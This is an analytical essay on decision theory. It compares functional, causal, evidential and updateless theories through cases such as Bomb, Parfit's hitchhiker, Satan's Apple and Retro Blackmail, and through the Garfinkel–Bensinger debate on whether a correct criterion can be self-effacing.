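MacAskill's description doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation sees when it chooses. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, raised this problem in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and considered two possibilities.

Suppose the simulation sees nothing in Left. It will take Left, as anyone would, so an agent who finds a bomb there can conclude that the predictor made a mistake. The prediction did not depend on what she would do if she saw a bomb. UDT therefore agrees with CDT and EDT that she should take Right.

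Now suppose that the simulation does see a bomb. An agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, which will end as soon as it has chosen. Let $p$ be the probability that she is real. If she cares only about herself, Left has an expected cost of $pL$ and Right an expected cost of $100p$, so Right is better for her however small $p$ is.

Her choice is different if, in case she is the simulation, she also cares about what happens to the real person. A simulation that takes Left saves that person \$100. Left is then better if

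$$(1-p)\times 100 \;>\; p\times (L-100), \quad \text{that is, if } \ pL < 100$$

Another commenter, Stuart Armstrong, argued that if the simulation reads the same note, the agent should take Left because she is almost certainly a simulation. She is almost certainly a simulation if she would take Left. The real person would then see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion cases, so $p$ is about 10<sup>-24</sup>, and Left is better as long as death is less bad than losing the same figure of \$10<sup>26</sup>. But if she would take Right, the real person almost always sees a bomb too, and $p$ is about one half. If she treats that probability as fixed when deciding, she should take Right as long as death is worse than losing \$200. Armstrong's argument therefore appeals most to people who already expect to take Left.

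His reply defends the act of taking Left as well as the policy. It gives the agent a reason to take Left while she is looking at the bomb, and it doesn't conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs, because an agent who might be a simulation isn't certain what her choice will lead to. But a causal decision theorist can accept the same reason. If she is the simulation, her taking Left causes the predictor to leave the box empty. The reply therefore does little to support FDT against CDT.

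Dai also saw a problem for his own theory, UDT. Its utility function ranks possible histories of the whole world, and nothing in such a history marks one of the people in it as "me". A follower of UDT therefore can't make her concern for the real person depend on whether she is that person. Dai thought that human beings plausibly do have selfish values of this kind, and that a version of MacAskill's argument "actually works" for them. He saw no such problem for AI systems, since giving them selfish values didn't seem sensible to him.

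A commenter objected that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. Dai replied that she could say she hadn't bound herself, and that given her values it was now rational to take Right. He wasn't sure how to answer her unless such values are somehow wrong, and the commenter agreed that taking Right would be rational for her. Both accepted that, at least for selfish agents, the rational act may not be the one they would have wanted to commit to.

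Opponents of FDT can also try to remove the agent's doubt about whether she is the simulation. The post on Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she isn't the simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's post had anticipated this move, suggesting that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. If so, the stipulated case is impossible, but that claim is controversial, and FDT was not supposed to depend on it.

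In July 2026 another writer published a revised version of the case, called Bomb\*, which specifies what the prediction is about. The boxes are transparent, and the predictor has predicted what the agent would do in exactly this situation, with a bomb visible in Left. The description doesn't mention a simulation. The \$100 fee would hardly matter to the last person in the universe, so the box on the right instead contains a glitter bomb that will take her hours to clean up.

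The prediction in Bomb\* depends on what the agent would do if she saw a bomb, so a follower of FDT can't avoid the problem by supposing that the simulation saw an empty box. The agent also has no particular reason to think she might be a simulation, unless predicting someone accurately always requires a conscious copy. Armstrong's defence of Left doesn't extend to this version, because he thought the agent should take Right if she knew the prediction and the predictor hadn't used a simulation. Defenders of FDT must therefore claim that a real person should knowingly burn to death to follow the best policy. The writer who devised Bomb\* suggests that this may seem less absurd when described as keeping a commitment to one's past self, but doesn't think this description ultimately succeeds.

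### Is Guaranteed Payoffs a neutral principle?

Some of MacAskill's commenters protested that Guaranteed Payoffs simply assumes CDT. This isn't quite right, because followers of EDT also satisfy it. Both theories take the agent's observation as given when they compare her acts. If observing $x$ makes her certain that the world is in state $s$, then on either theory

$$EU(a) = U(a, s)$$

for every act $a$, where $U(a,s)$ is the utility of doing $a$ in that state. The best act is then whichever has the highest payoff in $s$. FDT doesn't take the observation as given, so the equation need not hold for it.

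Guaranteed Payoffs is therefore neutral between CDT and EDT, but not between either of them and FDT. It already assumes that an agent should evaluate her acts in light of what she has observed, as does a similar principle that Garfinkel calls Don't Make Things Worse. FDT satisfies a weaker principle, that an agent who is certain of the state of the world should choose the act with the highest payoff if that state never depended on what she would choose. For example, if a careless builder had left the bomb in the box, FDT would recommend taking Right.

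Heighn argues that MacAskill's principle supports FDT if we apply it at the moment when the predictor models the agent's decision. There is no bomb in Left at that moment, and someone who would take Left is virtually guaranteed to find it empty. But the principle is about what an agent should do when she knows what each of her acts will lead to. The agent who has to choose a box knows that Left will kill her, and applying the principle to an earlier moment doesn't tell us what she should do now.

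Armstrong pointed out that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids the hitchhiker to pay the driver once she is safely in town. Anyone confident that she should pay has a reason to reject the principle. MacAskill can accept the result, because he thinks refusing to pay may be the right act even for someone who ought to be disposed to pay.

One can reject the principle and still think that the agent in Bomb should take Right. Gauthier's later theory combines these views. It implies that the hitchhiker should pay, because her willingness to pay saved her life, but that the agent in Bomb should take Right, because a willingness to take Left brings her nothing. The case can therefore count against FDT even if the principle doesn't, but only for people who find it clear, independently of any theory, that she shouldn't take Left. Not everyone does. One commenter said that his intuition was to take the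 bomb, because he would certainly have committed to doing so in advance.

Another commenter doubted that people's reactions to Bomb are reliable, since people tend to misjudge tiny chances of terrible outcomes. He said most people wouldn't press a button that gave them \$100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. If they refuse because they consider such a death worse than losing \$10<sup>26</sup>, FDT also tells them to take Right in Bomb. If they refuse because they can't grasp how small the chance is, they may be making the same mistake about the policy of taking Left.

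People may also find the predictor's error rate impossible to believe. Someone who saw a bomb would probably suspect that she had been misinformed, and even a slight suspicion can change what FDT recommends. If death is as bad as losing \$10 million, the best policy is to take Right whenever the chance that the predictor just tossed a coin is more than about 1 in 50,000. The case stipulates that there is no such chance, but it is hard to be sure that one's reaction takes this into account.

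The commenter who was worried about tiny chances suggested replacing the bomb with a \$1,000 fine and having the predictor err more often. If it errs in 1% of cases, the policy of taking Left costs \$10 on average and the policy of taking Right costs \$99. Someone who sees that the fine is in Left can still pay \$100 to avoid it, and FDT still recommends taking the fine. This version removes the horror and the incredible odds, so anyone who still finds FDT's advice absurd is probably not misjudging a tiny risk. But the advice now costs her only \$900, slightly less than leaving the \$1,000 behind when both boxes are full, and people who are willing to do that may well be willing to take the fine.

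## Can a criterion be correct if it tells agents not to follow it?

According to CDT, the agent in Bomb should take Right, but before the predictor acted, she should have made herself someone who would take Left. So under CDT, agents who can foresee such predictions should stop following CDT. The dispute with FDT largely depends on how much this counts against CDT.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Ben Garfinkel argued about this online in November 2019. Bensinger said that the main argument against causal decision theory (CDT) is that it tends to get people less utility, and that its failure to endorse itself is secondary. Garfinkel replied that getting less utility can't show CDT to be false unless one adds a premise about self-endorsement.

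### The missing premise

Garfinkel set out the argument in five steps to show where it relies on the premise. He called the causal criterion R_CDT and the procedure of always satisfying it P_CDT.

1. Agents who run P_CDT earn less expected utility over their lifetimes than agents who run certain other procedures.
2. Agents should run whichever procedure will earn them the most expected utility over their lifetimes.
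3. So agents should not run P_CDT.
4. If agents should not run the procedure of following a criterion, that criterion is not correct.
5. So R_CDT is not correct.

Garfinkel calls step 4 *No Self-Effacement*, borrowing Parfit's term for theories that tell people to stop believing them. Without it, the argument ends at step 3, which a supporter of R_CDT can accept. R_CDT itself implies that the hitchhiker should become someone who pays her debts, if she can do so before the driver looks at her. A false consequence would refute R_CDT, but the people who make this argument think that step 3 is true.

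Garfinkel noted that step 2 doesn't specify whether to calculate expected utility causally or in some other way, but he didn't think this mattered much. If the predictor has yet to act, it doesn't matter, because the agent should change her procedure under CDT too. But if the predictor has already acted, changing it won't cause any gain, so a causal decision theorist can reject the argument before step 4.

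Because the theories define expected utility differently, Bensinger wanted to compare the utility that agents actually get on average. Garfinkel answered that even FDT evaluates decisions by their expected results, and that someone who takes a bad gamble and gets lucky hasn't chosen rationally. Averaging over many agents would remove most of the luck, but the two sides would still disagree about which agents to include.

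### Two principles that conflict

Garfinkel rejects No Self-Effacement because it conflicts with *Don't Make Things Worse*, which he finds far more plausible. This principle is that it is never rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse, and it is very similar to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs.

In one example of the conflict, a stranger offers an agent \$1,000 to swallow a pill that will change how she makes decisions, so that tomorrow she will choose to burn a \$1 note. He pays her immediately and will never ask for the money back.

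1. If she refuses the pill, she will certainly end up \$999 worse off than if she swallows it. By Don't Make Things Worse, refusing is irrational. If at least one of her two options is rational, she should swallow the pill.
2. By No Self-Effacement, a procedure that it is rational to adopt selects only rational acts. Burning the note is therefore rational.
3. When tomorrow comes, burning the note will definitely leave her \$1 poorer. By Don't Make Things Worse, burning it is irrational.

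Burning the note can't be both rational and irrational, so no criterion can satisfy both principles unless it implies that people sometimes have no rational option.

No Self-Effacement is worded differently in the second step than in Garfinkel's step 4, but the two versions are equivalent. P_CDT always selects acts that are rational under R_CDT, so if R_CDT recommends a procedure that sometimes selects other acts, it recommends that the agent stop running P_CDT.

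This example has no predictor, and FDT also counts burning the note as a mistake. The stranger paid because the agent swallowed the pill, and his payment didn't depend on what her decision function would output when she held the note. FDT therefore recommends adopting a procedure that will make a choice FDT considers irrational, so its defenders also have a reason to be wary of No Self-Effacement.

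The conflict also defeats a quick argument against CDT that Bensinger's remarks suggested. He argued that CDT loses its main attraction once one sees that it recommends adopting a procedure that will sometimes make things worse. Garfinkel tried to turn this into a proof. R_CDT implies that adopting such a procedure is rational, and Don't Make Things Worse implies that some of the procedure's choices are irrational. But R_CDT also implies that those choices are irrational, so there is no contradiction yet. Adding No Self-Effacement would produce one, but it conflicts with Don't Make Things Worse, which the argument already uses.

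### Is it odd to commit oneself to an irrational act?

Garfinkel tested his intuitions on a variant of Bomb with a single transparent box. A predictor who errs about once in a trillion cases puts \$1 million in the box if he predicts that the agent will open it, and a bomb if he predicts that she won't. The agent sees a bomb. She badly wants to live, and if she leaves the box alone, she can go home to her family and a long, healthy life. Garfinkel finds it deeply irrational for her to open the box.

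He then imagines her at an earlier time, when she could take a pill that would make her open the box even if she saw a bomb. Suppose that the prediction depends on what she would do in that situation. Without the pill, she will almost certainly find a bomb and leave with nothing. If $L$ is the sum of money that would be as bad to lose as dying in the explosion, the pill is worth about

$$(1-10^{-12})\times 1{,}000{,}000 \;-\; 10^{-12}\times L$$

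dollars to her. This is positive as long as $L$ is less than about \$10<sup>18</sup>, or a million trillion dollars. Garfinkel thinks it is rational for her to take the pill, and sees nothing very odd in the idea that people can rationally commit themselves to violating principles of rationality later.

Garfinkel also pointed out that moral philosophers tolerate self-effacement. Few think utilitarianism is refuted if it implies that people should not decide by utilitarian reasoning. He cited the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on consequentialism, which holds that a criterion can be self-effacing without being self-refuting. He asked why decision theorists should be stricter.

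The comparison between CDT and utilitarianism is only partly apt. Garfinkel says that utilitarian reasoning can backfire because it takes a lot of effort and because other people react badly to those who engage in it. An ideal agent who calculated instantly would avoid the effort, whereas an ideal follower of CDT still finds an empty box in Newcomb's problem. But even an ideal utilitarian would lose friends who could foresee that she would betray them for the greater good. Her friends respond to what she would do, as the predictor does. Anyone who thinks that this problem doesn't refute utilitarianism needs to explain why a similar problem refutes CDT, though a critic could reply that moral philosophers have been too lenient toward utilitarianism.

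### Does the intuition cover policies too?

Bensinger objected that a policy of always following Don't Make Things Worse makes things worse, because someone with that policy will rarely see two full boxes. Garfinkel accepted this but regarded it as another way of saying that R_CDT is self-effacing.

Another participant doubted that the intuition behind the principle is only about acts. He said it could also be put as the idea that making things definitely worse is not good policy, or that a rational person would not do it. Both sound about as obvious as Garfinkel's version until one thinks about predictors. CDT conflicts with the version about policy, because it recommends adopting policies that sometimes make things definitely worse. He argued that if CDT fits only some natural versions of an idea, the idea doesn't fully support CDT.

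Garfinkel replied that his own intuition is about acts. He also considered a principle against committing to a policy that will sometimes make things definitely worse, but found it far less compelling. He would change his mind only if someone showed that anyone who finds the principle about acts compelling should find the principle about policies nearly as compelling, and he saw no reason to think so.

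The participant's point weakens CDT's advantage but doesn't give FDT one. FDT conflicts with all three versions, because it holds that making things definitely worse is sometimes rational, sometimes good policy, and sometimes what a rational person would do. He acknowledged that the intuition favours R_CDT over its FDT counterpart.

Another contributor found it strange that opening the box with the bomb makes things worse from the agent's current point of view but better from her earlier one. He suggested that, according to UDT, seeing the bomb changes what she cares about. She used to care about what would happen whether or not she saw a bomb, but now she cares only about the situation she is in. He thought people tend to change in this way and wasn't sure that they shouldn't, which made UDT seem less clearly superior to him.

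### Would CDT choose FDT?

MacAskill argued that each decision theory does best by its own way of calculating expected utility. Abram Demski, commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replied that if followers of CDT and EDT could choose a procedure for future problems, they would choose FDT over their own theory in many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. Followers of FDT would choose FDT, and Demski considered this difference important.

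Suppose a predictor will examine the agent tomorrow and then set out the two transparent boxes. Adopting FDT today will make her far more likely to find box B full. All three theories therefore recommend adopting FDT, but only an agent who already follows FDT can take this advice without changing her decision procedure.

Demski calls this a "level-crossing argument". He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should select the best acts. In his view, distinguishing carefully between procedures and acts makes the argument clearer without blocking it. He doesn't claim that only FDT is consistent in this way, and he allows that it may not be fully consistent.

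Demski is right that the theories differ here, and MacAskill's remark about expected utility doesn't explain the difference away. But the claim that the best policies select the best acts restates No Self-Effacement, so Garfinkel and MacAskill will reject it. Demski does make that premise more attractive by showing that FDT can satisfy it in cases where its rivals can't.

The argument also applies only to predictions that nobody has made yet. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born. Nothing she does can cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends that she keep following CDT, even though she can expect to leave with only \$1,000. For this reason, the procedure that CDT would recommend adopting, known as son-of-CDT, is not quite FDT.

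Self-endorsement is also easy. The rule of picking whichever option comes first alphabetically will pick itself from any list of rules in which its name comes first. FDT's endorsement of itself is therefore weak evidence in its favour, and Demski's argument depends on the claim that a theory's failure to endorse itself is strong evidence against it.

### Burning the followers of FDT

MacAskill's example of a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake creates a problem for No Self-Effacement, though he doesn't say so. Suppose a follower of FDT lives in this world, and she can adopt a different procedure today, before the executioners come tomorrow. She will burn if her decision function outputs "keep following FDT" and live if it outputs "switch", so FDT recommends switching. By step 4 of Garfinkel's argument, FDT is therefore not the correct criterion.

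One can construct a similar case for CDT, EDT or any other theory that evaluates each decision by what would follow from it. If people burned everyone who followed the theory, and its followers could switch to another theory in time, it would recommend switching as long as it gave weight to staying alive. If No Self-Effacement holds without restriction, it refutes all of these theories.

Garfinkel's R_UDT avoids this problem because it judges acts by whichever procedure is best over a lifetime. If people burn followers of FDT, a different procedure is best, and R_UDT endorses the acts that procedure selects. Nobody could punish whichever procedure is best, because the punishment would stop it from being the best.

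But R_UDT avoids this problem only because it makes the rationality of acts depend on the merits of procedures, which is what causal decision theorists deny. It can also make the right answer to Newcomb's problem depend on whom the executioners spare, though few people on either side of the dispute think the answer depends on that. If the executioners spared only people who follow CDT, the best lifetime procedure would be P_CDT, and it would be rational to take both boxes. It would be rational to take one if they spared only followers of FDT.

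A defender of the premise might say that it applies only to the actual world, where nobody burns decision theorists. The premise would then not refute FDT now, but FDT would become false if such a custom arose. The premise might not refute CDT either, since Schwarz thinks that situations like Newcomb's problem practically never occur in a world like ours.

### Can fairness rescue the premise?

Defenders of FDT could instead apply No Self-Effacement only to fair problems, whose payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, but the executioners' world is not.

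We have good reason to treat the two cases differently. The executioners burn a follower of FDT whatever choices she makes, so her wish to switch is not evidence about the quality of those choices. A two-boxer, however, finds an empty box because of what she would choose. When CDT recommends that she become a one-boxer, it recommends making a choice that it later counts as irrational.

A causal decision theorist will object to the words "or would do". Two-boxers gain \$1,000 by their choice and lose the million because of a prediction about that choice. In her view, the predictor rewards a disposition, much as the executioners punish a procedure. She could define fairness more narrowly, so that a problem is fair only if the payoff depends solely on what the agent actually does. Newcomb's problem would then be unfair, and CDT's self-effacement there would be harmless. Unless FDT's defenders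 can give an independent reason to include predictions, their restricted premise begs the question against her.

The narrower definition doesn't protect CDT completely. Meacham discusses Satan's Apple, a case from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes by making each offer twice as quickly as the last. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of value.

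Eve believes that accepting one piece won't affect whether she accepts any of the others. A single piece can't make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so whatever she does about the rest, she is better off accepting it. If she follows CDT, she accepts every piece and ends up with

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\cdots\right) - 10 \;=\; -9$$

If Eve had stopped after 100 pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. CDT itself would rank the strategy of stopping there above the one its followers carry out. Satan makes no predictions, and the result depends only on what Eve does. A causal decision theorist can reply that nobody makes infinitely many decisions in two minutes, and that a theory may be correct for finite agents even if it fails in such a case.

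### When should a rule recommend itself?

Meacham proposes a more careful test than No Self-Effacement. Following Brian Skyrms, he treats the choice of a decision rule as itself a decision problem. A strategy, in his sense, assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face. A rule recommends itself, given certain beliefs and values, if it ranks the strategy its followers would carry out at least as high as any other.

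This test bears more directly on the charge against FDT than a comparison of mental procedures would. Meacham takes decision theory to be about which acts people ought to perform, not how they ought to reason. His strategies are lists of acts, so the effort of calculating doesn't affect the result. A causal decision theorist therefore can't dismiss the test as concerning only methods of deliberation.

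Meacham doesn't expect any rule to recommend itself in every case. Someone may know that a coin landed heads but also know that she will forget this before she can bet on it. Her rule may then recommend a strategy of always betting on heads over following the rule with a faulty memory. A person who now cares about everyone's happiness may expect to care only about money later in life, and her rule won't now recommend what she will do then. An alcoholic may do best by going to a bar for the atmosphere and not drinking, but if she expects to give in, her rule will recommend staying at home.

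Meacham sets these failures aside because they don't reflect badly on the rule, and considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep the same values and follow the rule without lapses. Even for these agents, EDT fails to recommend itself in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent, and CDT fails to recommend itself in Satan's Apple. He calls this a prima facie reason to look for another rule.

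Meacham's exception for changing values could apply to the agent in Bomb only if seeing the bomb changes what she cares about. Causal decision theorists would normally say that she has learned something and that her values have stayed the same. To use the exception, they would have to accept UDT's description of what happens when people learn.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne offered a different excuse, that Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself. If Satan also let her commit to a finite number of pieces, standard decision theory would allow her to do so, and she could stay in Eden. Meacham replies that this is a different problem with extra options, and that good advice in one situation doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice in another. He accepts that a rule deserves no blame for a bad result that every rule would produce, but some rules keep Eve in Eden even if she can't bind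 herself.

One of them is his own "cohesive" decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would have wanted to bind herself to. It ranks each strategy $s$ by

$$\mathrm{CoEU}(s) = \sum_i ic(w_i : s)\cdot iu(w_i)$$

where the $w_i$ are the ways the world might be, $ic(w_i : s)$ is the agent's initial probability for $w_i$ on the supposition that she follows $s$, and $iu(w_i)$ is the value she initially gave it. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Eve can follow a strategy that stops after finitely many pieces. No such strategy is the very best, since she could always take one more piece, so Meacham lets her choose one that comes close enough.

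Meacham says that cohesive theories recommend themselves where CDT and EDT fail to. He cautions that he defined self-recommendation for rules that use the agent's current beliefs and values, while the version of these theories above uses her initial ones. He also gives a version that fits the definition, using her current values and her current estimate of what her initial beliefs might have been.

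Cohesive theories also have problems. Their evidential versions recommend leaving the \$1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent. They also recommend that the alcoholic go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she believes she will probably drink if she goes. This advice is worse for her than CDT's and shows the danger of choosing an act because it belongs to an excellent plan that one is unlikely to complete.

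Meacham concludes that a theory's failure to recommend itself is a demerit to weigh alongside its other merits and faults. This view is easier to defend than No Self-Effacement, and Garfinkel partly agrees with it. He grants that R_CDT's self-effacement is some evidence against R_CDT, but he thinks R_UDT's violation of Don't Make Things Worse is stronger evidence against R_UDT. On this view, Garfinkel's five steps give a reason to doubt CDT but fall well short of refuting it.

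### Could every criterion be wrong?

The participant who had questioned the scope of Don't Make Things Worse wondered whether any criterion is correct. He compared the conflict to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no system for combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Perhaps no criterion of rationality can meet all our demands either. Once people agree that CDT never makes things worse and that UDT is the better general policy, there may be nothing left to dispute.

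Garfinkel answered that people who find such a conflict among their assumptions often just give one of them up. Someone who thinks that a politician is both hopelessly incompetent and carrying out a brilliant secret plan may notice that the two descriptions don't fit together. She will usually stop believing one of them rather than conclude that the politician doesn't exist. Garfinkel likewise gave up the assumption that the correct criterion can't tell agents not to follow it.

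The participant pointed out that we have independent evidence that the politician exists, and asked what evidence there is for a single correct criterion. The incompatibility of the two principles isn't such evidence, because they could be incompatible whether there is one correct criterion or none. Garfinkel conceded that there may be none. If there is one, he tentatively finds R_CDT more plausible than R_UDT.

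## Can one keep causal decision theory for acts and adopt a functional-style procedure?

Garfinkel thinks CDT may be the correct standard for acts even though it sometimes recommends running another procedure. Anyone who agrees still has to decide which procedure to run. MacAskill takes up this question at the end of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks academic decision theorists say too little about what sort of agent to become, and he credits the LessWrong community with paying more attention to it. But he doesn't think answering that question requires a new theory of rational acts, because causal decision theorists can evaluate agents and procedures as well as acts.

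His model is global utilitarianism. Adams applied the test of utility to motives, and global utilitarianism applies it to everything one can evaluate, including acts, motives, rules and characters. It judges each of them by its own consequences, so a right act needn't come from the right motive or conform to the right rules. MacAskill proposes to treat expected utility in the same way. In the notation for CDT, his *global CDT* holds that the right member of any set $X$ of alternatives is

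$$\underset{x\in X}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(x)\big)$$

If $X$ contains the acts now open to the agent, the formula is ordinary CDT. If $X$ contains dispositions or decision procedures, the formula ranks them by what having them would cause.

MacAskill also mentions a theory closer to rule-consequentialism. On that theory, the right rules are those that would have the best results if every agent followed them, and the right act is the one that conforms to them. He considers global CDT more promising. Unlike the rule-based theory, global CDT never changes CDT's verdict on an act.

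### Verdicts on acts and on dispositions

MacAskill's main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. MacAskill says that defecting is the right act, assuming the other player would use the money poorly, but that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. The assumption matters because someone who cares about good results in general might not want to take money from a person who would spend it well.

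He says only that "similar things" are true of blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker, but it isn't hard to fill in the details.

| Case | Right act | Right disposition | How the disposition causes a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Other people can tell that she cooperates, so they cooperate with her |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the money once home | Pay | The driver can tell that she would pay, so he rescues her |
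| Blackmail | Pay | Refuse | The blackmailer can tell that she would refuse, so he leaves her alone |

In each case the disposition has to make enough of a difference to what the other person does. Suppose that the other player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability $a$ if the agent is a cooperator and $b$ if she is a defector. Being a cooperator is then worth $2a$ to her, and being a defector is worth $3b + (1-b) = 1 + 2b$. It is better to be a cooperator if

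$$a - b > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So her disposition has to raise the other player's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. The act of defecting gains her 1 whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

MacAskill gives three reasons why a cooperative disposition might benefit an agent. She may face the dilemma repeatedly, her future opportunities to cooperate may depend on whether she has cooperated before, and other people may be able to tell what she is like without seeing what she does in the dilemma. The first two reasons can support the cooperative act as well as the disposition, since CDT may recommend cooperating today if that leads to profitable dealings next week. CDT's verdicts on the act and the disposition differ when other people respond to her character independently of her present act, or when nobody will respond to that act because she is playing for the last time.

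Sometimes a disposition cannot cause a gain. If the other player chose long ago, based on facts about the agent that she can no longer change, becoming a cooperator now would only lose her money. Global CDT then recommends both defecting and being a defector.

### Changing the agent's preferences

Schwarz suggests that a causal decision theorist could also get the benefits of cooperating and resisting blackmail by having different desires. *On Functional Decision Theory* considers the argument that such situations have probably been common in human history, so one might expect natural selection to have favoured people who make the choices that CDT calls irrational. Schwarz answers that people could have come to behave the same way by acquiring different desires. He recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for a fuller account.

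His example of the two clones under arrest involved someone who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. With the payoffs above, she could care somewhat less than that. Let $w$ be the value she places on a unit of the other player's payoff, compared with a unit of her own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth $2 + 2w$ to her and defecting is worth 3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth $3w$ and defecting is worth $1 + w$. In both cases cooperating is better if

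$$w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If a follower of causal decision theory cares more than half as much about the other player as about herself, she cooperates whatever she expects the other player to do.

For blackmail, Schwarz suggests a sense of pride or a vengeful streak. Suppose that exposure would cost Donald $R$, that Stormy demands $d$, and that bringing her down with him is worth $v$ to him. He refuses to pay if

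$$v > R - d$$

If exposure would cost him \$100,000 and she demands \$99,000, a fairly mild wish for revenge is enough, since it only has to be worth more than \$1,000 to him. If she demands \$1, it has to be worth more than \$99,999.

This proposal avoids the awkward combination of a right disposition and a wrong act, because Donald's refusal will cause the result he most wants and is therefore rational according to CDT. But his desire for revenge is less selective than a decision procedure could be. It would lead him to ruin himself over \$1 even when the blackmailer ignores how her victims respond, whereas FDT recommends paying in that case. The proposal also doesn't extend to Newcomb's problem, where caring about other people gives the agent no reason to leave \$1,000 behind unless someone else would get it.

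### Which procedure would CDT adopt?

If an agent keeps her preferences and uses CDT to choose which procedure to run, the choice depends on when she makes it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) illustrate this with a machine that can rewrite its own code. They wanted to know whether its programmers could safely leave it to improve its own decision theory.

The machine starts out following CDT. At time 1 it can change its procedure, and at time 2 someone copies it. At time 3 each of the two machines can change its procedure, and at time 4 they play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, with the payoffs above. At time 1, CDT recommends changing to a procedure that cooperates with the copy, because the copy will inherit the new procedure, so both will cooperate and each will get 2 instead of 1. If the machine misses this chance, CDT recommends no change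 at time 3. Whatever the other machine does, switching to cooperation would lose 1, because it wouldn't cause the other machine to switch too.

The machine has the same preferences at both times. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that preferences alone don't determine which decision is best, and that one also needs a way to work out what would happen if the agent decided differently. CDT's method gives different results at time 1 and time 3 because copying the machine cuts a causal connection.

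Garfinkel similarly argued that the procedure CDT recommends depends on who is choosing it. Someone who follows CDT and is building twin AI systems should make them cooperate with each other, since her design affects both. But if one of the twins followed CDT and could choose its own procedure after they were built, it should commit itself to defecting.

The procedure that CDT recommends adopting at time $t$ is son-of-CDT. If $\pi$ is a policy that covers all the agent's later choices, CDT recommends adopting

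$$\pi_t = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_t\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{adopt } \pi \text{ at } t)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the expected value given what the agent knows at $t$. If a predictor examines her after $t$, the prediction is causally downstream of what she adopts, so son-of-CDT takes account of how her policy will affect it. If a predictor examined her before $t$, adopting a policy can't change the result, and son-of-CDT treats the prediction as fixed.

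Suppose she adopts a procedure on Tuesday. One predictor examined her on Monday and has already either filled an opaque box or left it empty. A second predictor will examine her on Wednesday and then fill another opaque box or leave it empty. On Thursday she faces two Newcomb problems, one with each predictor, and each has its own transparent box containing \$1,000. Both predictors are 99% accurate about what people do on Thursday, whichever procedure those people run. Let $p$ be her probability on Tuesday that Monday's predictor has filled its box.

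| Procedure | Monday's predictor | Wednesday's predictor | Expected winnings, calculated causally on Tuesday | Average winnings of people who run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both | Takes both | $1{,}000{,}000p + 12{,}000$ | \$22,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | Takes both | Takes one | $1{,}000{,}000p + 991{,}000$ | \$1,001,000 |
| FDT | Takes one | Takes one | $1{,}000{,}000p + 990{,}000$ | \$1,980,000 |

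On Tuesday, CDT assigns adopting son-of-CDT an expected value \$1,000 higher than adopting FDT, whatever $p$ is. But people who run son-of-CDT end up with \$979,000 less on average than people who run FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that this difference comes from Monday's predictions, which nobody could affect on Tuesday. Her disagreement with FDT about which boxes to take therefore extends to which procedure to adopt.

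### What counts as a later prediction?

Bensinger illustrated why timing matters with a woman who adopts son-of-CDT when she turns 20. She and nine other people must each choose between voting and staying at home to watch a film. The film brings a small but certain benefit, while voting brings a larger one only if all ten vote. According to Bensinger, she will take account of similarities between her thinking and the others' that developed in the summer after her birthday, when they spent time together and discussed voting. She will ignore similarities that developed the summer before, or that came from growing up with the same teachers. He found no principled reason for this distinction.

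Garfinkel doubted that son-of-CDT would take account of such similarities, because changing herself wouldn't cause the other people to vote. Bensinger answered that a change can affect copies made later. That is true, and a change may also affect friends who pick up her way of thinking. But if all ten people come to think alike after her birthday because they heard the same lecture, her adopting a new procedure still doesn't influence the others. A similarity matters to son-of-CDT only if adopting the procedure helped to produce it, and the date is just a rough guide to that.

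The same is true of predictions. Someone may make a prediction next year based on information about what the agent was like last year. Son-of-CDT treats that prediction as fixed, even though nobody has made it yet. Soares and Fallenstein built their main objection on this possibility.

### Retro Blackmail

In their example, a wealthy AI system faces an honest researcher who is very good at predicting what such systems will do. The researcher has a computer virus that would cost each of them \$150 million. He can release it and then demand \$100 million from the system to deactivate it. He dislikes risk, so he will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay.

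If the researcher hasn't yet obtained the system's code, CDT recommends that the system change itself so that it would refuse to pay, because he will then read the new code and leave the system alone. In Retro Blackmail, however, he already has a copy of the original code. The system can still change itself before he decides whether to release the virus, but he knows this and uses the original code to predict whether it will change itself and whether it will then pay.

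Let $r$ be the system's probability that he will release the virus. According to CDT, $r$ doesn't depend on whether the system now changes itself, because he is studying the old code. The expected losses, in millions of dollars, are therefore

$$\text{change and refuse: } \ 150r$$

$$\text{stay the same and pay: } \ 100r$$

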